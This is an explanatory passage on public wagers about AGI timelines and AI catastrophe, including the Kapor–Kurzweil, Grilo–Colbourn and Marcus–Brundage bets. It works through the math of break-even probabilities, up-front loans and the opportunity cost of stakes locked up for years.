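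Kapor and Kurzweil's rules are much stricter than the usual idea of the Turing test. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed interview with each of four participants, a computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank well against the three people on how human they seemed.

Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, which a machine could not convincingly learn about from text. Kurzweil expected computing power and knowledge of the brain to keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil's side of the bet looks much better now than in 2002, but somebody still has to run the test, and passing it would meet only part of the criteria for even Metaculus' easier AGI question.

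### Grilo's bets against doom and disruption

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed consequences. His bets cover both dates and catastrophe. In one offer, he would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and would collect the same sum in January 2029 if it didn't.

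His best-known bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, runs until the end of 2027. The money goes first to Colbourn's side, to support PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Colbourn said he would have preferred five years but accepted an earlier date to make the first bet of its kind happen.

This bet can do almost nothing to inform the public debate about risk. Nobody will be alive to learn the result if Colbourn is right, and a win for Grilo would barely distinguish a person who gave extinction a 1% chance by 2027 from one who gave it 20%.

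A smaller bet is easier to learn from. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* concerns whether unemployment will exceed 8% by the middle of 2027. In the United States it was about 4% in 2024. One reader sided against Manheim, arguing that people who lose office jobs can move to physical work, which robots won't be good enough to take over so soon. The reader added that 2029 could be different. Money would keep most of its value in a country with 8% unemployment, so a winner could enjoy the prize. But a recession could raise unemployment without AI, and unemployment could stay low while companies were still learning to use AI that could do most office work.

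### When money loses its value

The most common objection to betting on AGI is that the winner may have no use for the money. Somebody who expects AGI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, gains little from collecting $1,000 afterwards. If money after the event is worth only a fraction v of what it is worth now, the break-even probability for the person betting on the event becomes

p = S / (S + v × W)

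For an even bet with v at 10%, the required probability is 1 / 1.1, or 91%, so an offer that appears to require 50% confidence is as demanding as Brundage's. If v is zero, no probability is high enough. A reader raised this objection to Grilo's superintelligence offer. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be fatal would either die before collecting the prize or survive and owe 10,000 dollars.

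Short-timeline forecasters who turn down such bets may therefore be sincere. Barnett and Besiroglu addressed this problem by betting on events that would come well before AGI, when money would still matter. That works if both sides agree that the earlier events are informative, but Barnett's refusal to change his dates shows that they can easily disagree.

### Paying first

The other solution is for the sceptic to pay first. The worried person can spend the money now and repays a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan on whether the world will end by 2030 works this way.

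Suppose a sceptic lends a worried researcher €10,000 for five years, and that both could otherwise earn 5% a year. After five years the €10,000 would have grown to €12,763. If R is the repayment and p the probability that a catastrophe cancels it, the loan is fair when

(1 − p) × R = €12,763

The researcher thinks p is 40%, so she expects to gain from any repayment below €21,272. The sceptic thinks p is 1% and needs at least €12,892. If they settle on €17,000, both expect to gain. The researcher expects to repay 0.6 × €17,000, or €10,200, for money worth €12,763. The sceptic expects to receive 0.99 × €17,000, or €16,830. With a €17,000 repayment, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 1 − 12,763/17,000, or about 25%, and the interest rate is about 11% a year.

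This arrangement only makes sense for the researcher if she spends the money before the catastrophe. A more serious weakness is that she could borrow from a bank instead, since a bank loan also goes unpaid if everyone dies. At 10% interest, she would owe the bank €16,105 after five years, compared with €17,000 to the sceptic, so the bank loan is better for her however likely she thinks doom is. If she has €10,000 in savings, spending it costs her only the €12,763 it would have become. The sceptic's loan is her best choice only if she has no spare savings and no cheaper credit.

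Colbourn's critics made this point. One told him he would do better to donate a sum directly to PauseAI than to lock up twice as much, and never see it again, to get PauseAI the same sum now. When asked whether he could get a cheaper loan, Colbourn said he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15% over five years.

Lenders, by contrast, risk not being repaid. If the sceptic in the example also sees a 10% chance of default, the lowest acceptable repayment rises from €12,892 to about €14,300. Collateral would remove that risk, but borrowers with enough collateral probably don't need the loan.

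The chance of catastrophe implied by such a loan also depends on the assumed interest rate. Someone proposed an up-front payment to Grilo with interest at 4.5%, but he wanted more because he thought stocks might return around 10% a year over the next five years. A repayment of €17,000 implies a 27% chance of catastrophe at 4.5% interest, but about 5% at 10%. Two people could therefore agree on the loan while disagreeing about AI, if they expect different returns from the stock market.

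### Money locked up for years

Long bets are a poor investment even for the winner. Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a stake of $1,500 over nearly eight years, a return of less than 4% a year. If he had to set the stake aside and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the $1,500 would have grown by about $690, so betting would leave him worse off even if he were certain to win. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, renewed until the deadline. Not requiring deposits also reduces the problem, but then each side has to trust the other to pay in 2030.

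Some worried people have already staked much more on their beliefs by changing careers. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a machine-learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that somebody would invent AGI within five years, which again breaks even at a probability of 91%. He apologized for the size of the offer, explaining that he had given up a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety. His lost income was probably worth far more than any bet he could make online, but an observer can't tell from his career change what probability he had in mind.

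### Wording that drifts

The terms of a bet can also fail to measure what the bettors care about. Barnett meant MATH to represent difficult reasoning, but it turned out to contain mostly routine exercises. He later concluded that making a good timelines bet is "really, really hard". Kokotajlo and Erdil avoided some of this trouble by keeping their bet about AI assistants informal, but this left room to argue about who had won.

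Extra clauses can make a bet more ambiguous. One person who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet asked for a clause cancelling it if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months evaluating it before release, and asked whether that counted as slowing down. The person who proposed the clause wasn't sure.

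Marcus and Brundage have given their judges wide discretion to deal with such cases, and they agreed in advance that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of general intelligence. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that doing well on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, which requires flexible ability in unfamiliar situations. These positions are compatible, because strong evidence need not be sufficient and the bet's tasks are much broader than most benchmarks. If the judges find that AI has done eight of the ten tasks, Brundage will win the bet, but he and Marcus may still disagree about whether AGI exists.
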